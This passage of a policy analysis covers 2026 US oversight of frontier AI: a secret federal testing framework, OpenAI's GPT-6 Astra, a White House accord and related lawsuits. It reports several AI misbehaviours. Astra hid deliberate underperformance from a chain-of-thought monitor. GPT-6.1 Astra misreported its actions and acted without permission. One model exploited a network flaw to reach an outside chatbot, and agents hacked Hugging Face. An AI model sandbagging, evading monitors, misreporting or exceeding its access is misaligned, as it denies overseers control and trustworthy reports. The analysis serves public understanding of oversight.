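The June order based coverage on cyber capability, measured against a classified threshold. The August definition excludes open-weight models, which the order did not do, and adds two terms that nobody has defined. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) cites a source who said the government's definition amounted to "you know what I mean". The clearest public statement of the scope is a non-binding post on X by David Sacks in June. He wrote that the order should cover only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such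 as Mythos, and not each new version of an existing model, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

The limit on employees' access is also unclear. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets it as restricting how much a company's own staff can use the model while the government tests it. That would be a real burden on the developer, but it could help address harm from unreleased models, which review before release usually misses. An unreleased model was partly responsible when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. The limit could equally apply to government employees, since the June order required protections against insiders who might leak or steal a model.

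Leaving open models out of the framework makes sense given what a voluntary scheme can achieve. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers do not need. The exclusion is odd as a safety measure, though, because testing before release is most valuable for open models, whose weights nobody can recall once they are published.

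### Secrecy and the smaller developers

The June order classified only the benchmarking process and the threshold. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to "broadcast" the rest just because it was unclassified. Semafor asked the White House for its reasons and got no reply (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). Yet officials had told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

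Companies had seen a draft of the White House framework for testing AI models and sent back changes, but at the August meeting they could not scan or photograph the final copy, so they have had to work largely from memory. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by then a coalition from the left and the right was asking the White House to release it.

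There are good reasons to keep parts of such a document secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it, and knowing where the government stores unreleased models would help a spy. Neither reason applies to the basic procedure, such as which offices take part, how a company submits a model, and what officials do when they find a problem. Foreign governments also needed to know some of this. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any of them could count as "trusted partners" and get early access. The question had become a practical one for them in June, when the order against Anthropic cut off European users overnight.

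Smaller developers complained that firms that had not been at the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Open-source developers also feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved", Nolan reported, and some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

The second complaint is the stronger one. A large developer can tell customers that the government has tested its model, as Altman soon did, while a developer outside the scheme has no equivalent claim to make. However, a company still catching up avoids a review that could take a month. It is also unclear how many small firms officials left out. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies were in the room, but Forlini's sources described a variety of smaller ones. The White House said it was talking to "many more" than the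 three big laboratories.

Critics who disagree on most AI policy objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than the Biden administration's approach. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the work in the open and was co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act to make that happen.

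### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities are called the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model at this level.

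OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence. The company's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised it but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, it had an attack that worked on a build lacking some of the public version's protections. It adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate test, it started from an ordinary user's account and took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

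An outside firm, Irregular, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be right if the testers meant different things by "hardened". They show how much such ratings depend on judgement, even for cyber capability, which evaluators understand better than most risks.

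Altman confirmed shortly before the launch that the administration had reviewed Astra. He told Axios that the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). He called it productive but did not describe what officials had tested or asked for. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, exactly 30 days after the White House briefing, so a review that began under the finished framework cannot have exceeded the framework's maximum length.

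OpenAI said it decided on its own to launch. An internal safety group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen those safeguards. It attributed the delay to its own rules, and it is not known whether officials pressed for it.

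OpenAI then restricted access to the riskiest abilities itself. Ordinary users got a version of Astra that completed only 2.4% of test requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that a flaw can be attacked). Vetted defenders could apply for an access level called Daybreak Blue, where Astra completed 92% of the requests. Access began with a small group of testers. Anthropic had used much the same arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

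Astra's safeguards were better than before but not complete. Without outside filters, the model refused 91.5% of a set of cyber requests designed to get past its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it added protections against them.

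Other findings were less reassuring about OpenAI's ability to supervise Astra. One of OpenAI's safeguards reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and stops actions that look unauthorised. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide this, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases. The UK's AI Security Institute also concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had little time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent.

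Astra's launch did not cause the kind of conflict seen in June. The framework may have worked, because officials saw the model early and OpenAI came with strong safeguards and a plan for limited access. Or the review may have had little influence on a launch that OpenAI had already planned. The public evidence fits both explanations, and choosing between them would require knowing whether officials asked for any changes and whether OpenAI made them.

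There is no public report that any developer has released a model against official advice since August. But the June order subjects the testing to nondisclosure rules, so a developer could have ignored a private warning without outsiders finding out.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

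The accord is a single page, and the White House posted it online. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control. On 3 December officials met the signatories and agreed dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

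| What each company undertook in September | Date set in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed | 31 December 2026 |
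| An outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so at first an auditor may have little to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord leaves the companies to work out standards together, with no common testing method and no government-appointed auditor. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) had similarly criticised OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law, observing that audits and comparable safety reports come late in a sequence and that OpenAI had not stated what had to come before them.

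The accord also does not regulate releases. No signatory promised to show the government a model before launch or to hold back one that fails an audit. A company must fix the problems its auditor finds, but nothing requires it to fix them before it starts selling the model.

A signatory that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In early October Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, but nothing published by then gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* The task force has at least begun to follow up by helping to set the December dates.

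A company could still face consequences for breaking a promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a business that misleads customers about its own practices. A developer that advertised an outside audit and never commissioned one would be an easy case for the agency. The developer would also annoy an administration that can send an "is informed" letter. The accord mentions that lawmakers might one day turn its steps into law, and companies would make that more likely by ignoring the steps.

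That law is not close to being passed. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order and describes a move back towards light regulation. The task force plans to leave risk management mainly to industry, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report, so its report is due by mid-February 2027. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that it had commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability".

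### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Congress and the White House were unwilling to create a power to block releases, so others tried to block them under existing law. Florida had already sued OpenAI, and by late September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would apply while the case continued. Uthmeier said the state's demands included a bar on developing new AI models without additional safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*.

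If a judge granted Florida's motion, the order would go further than anything the Commerce Department did in June, because it would restrict development as well as release. It is also much harder to get. Lutnick needed only a letter, but Florida has to persuade a court that it will probably win and that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm. The judge would also have to decide which safeguards are enough, without a statute that defines them. OpenAI could object that a court in one state should not set the terms for a product sold nationwide. The court had not ruled on the motion when The Korea Times reported it.

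On 12 November, the consumer organisation Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

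The quotations are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger. They are weaker evidence that developing a model is an unfair practice, particularly since the legislature chose, in SB 53, to require disclosure instead of banning development. California's main law against unfair business practices allows a judge to order a business to stop. But since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, and a future catastrophe is hard to present as a past loss. The suit was three weeks old in early December, so the companies had barely begun to answer it.

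The FTC's inquiry is at an earlier stage, but its demands are legally enforceable. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

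A subpoena requires a company to hand over information but does not stop it from releasing anything. The FTC is investigating whether developers treated consumers unfairly or deceived them, for instance by overstating how safe their models were. If it found a violation, it could seek an order changing how a company designs or sells its models, and Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to such changes. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of Clayton's task force, which intends to rely on companies to police themselves, including two that the FTC is investigating.

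### Models that developers held back

OpenAI scrapped the release of Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the BBC that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was not always honest about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes acted without the user's permission. OpenAI also suspended training of its most powerful models that month, after a different model exploited a flaw in network settings to get answers from an outside chatbot. In November, OpenAI announced a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

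Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other developers would carry on.

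The companies gave up more through these decisions than through anything officials are known to have asked of them since July. A government review might not have led to the same result. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on honesty and obedience, so a tester looking for hacking skills could have passed it. The developer also sees far more of a model than a reviewer does in 30 days.

A voluntary pause is weak because the company can end it whenever it likes. OpenAI and Anthropic set the standard, judged whether the model met it and chose what to tell the public. Lawsuits, subpoenas and news of a series of hacking incidents gave them commercial reasons to be careful in those months. A developer with less to lose, or one falling behind, might have released GPT-6.1 Astra, and no American official had a clear legal power to block a release on the grounds that a model was dishonest.

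In the autumn of 2026, developers of closed American models decided for themselves whether to release them. Officials could delay a decision by asking, and they could still impose export controls if they disliked the developer's answer. That threat may have influenced what companies submitted and when, but officials did not publicly use it again.

### Checking the government's decision

Outsiders have almost no basis for judging whether the government was right to raise no objection to Astra, because the criteria and procedure are secret and officials have not explained their conclusions. Freedom of information law would probably not help much, since agencies can withhold classified material and companies' confidential business information. Most of the public evidence on Astra comes from OpenAI's system card, which also includes the British institute's results. Even the reports required by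 California's SB 53 give outsiders more information about a launch than the federal review does.

Axios reported in September that the framework also included no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by models before their release. The Hugging Face breach was one such incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for enforceable AI rules, argued that rules meant to protect the public do not work "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook".

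A developer that disagrees with the reviewers has no formal appeal, but it can release the model anyway. It probably could not challenge the advice in court, because judges normally review only an agency's final actions, and advice given during a voluntary test is not one. To get the advice changed, it would have to negotiate, which is easier for a company whose chief executive has direct access to the Commerce Secretary.

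Favouritism would be hard to detect. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that a government role in choosing early partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, wrote the Pentagon memo describing Anthropic as hostile. Published criteria are supposed to keep such connections from influencing reviews, though this one doesn't show that any review was biased.

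Such criteria might explain why officials treated Fable 5 and OpenAI's Astra differently. In June, they forced Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak, although weaker models could match its results. In September, they let OpenAI sell Astra, although OpenAI had rated the model Critical and found new jailbreaks during testing. Astra may have had better safeguards. OpenAI had also cooperated, officials had a process by then, and no competitor is known to have brought them an alarming report after the launch. Any of these could explain the difference, as could a preference for OpenAI.

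The government could let outsiders check its reviews without revealing secrets. For each model, it could publish the submission date, the length of the review and the general kind of change it requested, and give the classified reasons to a congressional committee. If reviews regularly took 30 days for one company's models and five for a rival's, people could ask why. With only a few covered models a year, it would take time to see a pattern, even with good records.

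Government review probably does little to protect a developer from lawsuits if its model causes harm. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence that a company took care, but not as a complete defence. The main exception is when a federal approval sets requirements that state law may not alter. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked injury claims over a medical device that had gone through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that had passed only a lighter review.

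The August framework is weaker than either process. The executive order expressly disclaims any licence or permit, so a developer could hardly argue to a judge that federal law had approved its design. It could tell a jury that government experts had tested the model and raised no objection, but to be persuasive it would have to show what the experts tested, and the nondisclosure rules might prevent that. The injured person's lawyers would have the developer's own documents, which in Astra's case record that OpenAI knew it was selling a model with Critical hacking ability.

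The review could even hurt the developer in court. If officials had warned of a particular flaw and the company released the model anyway, the warning would be strong evidence of carelessness, provided the court could see it. A company that expects to be sued therefore has a reason to prefer that reviewers write little down, which would make their decisions still harder to check.
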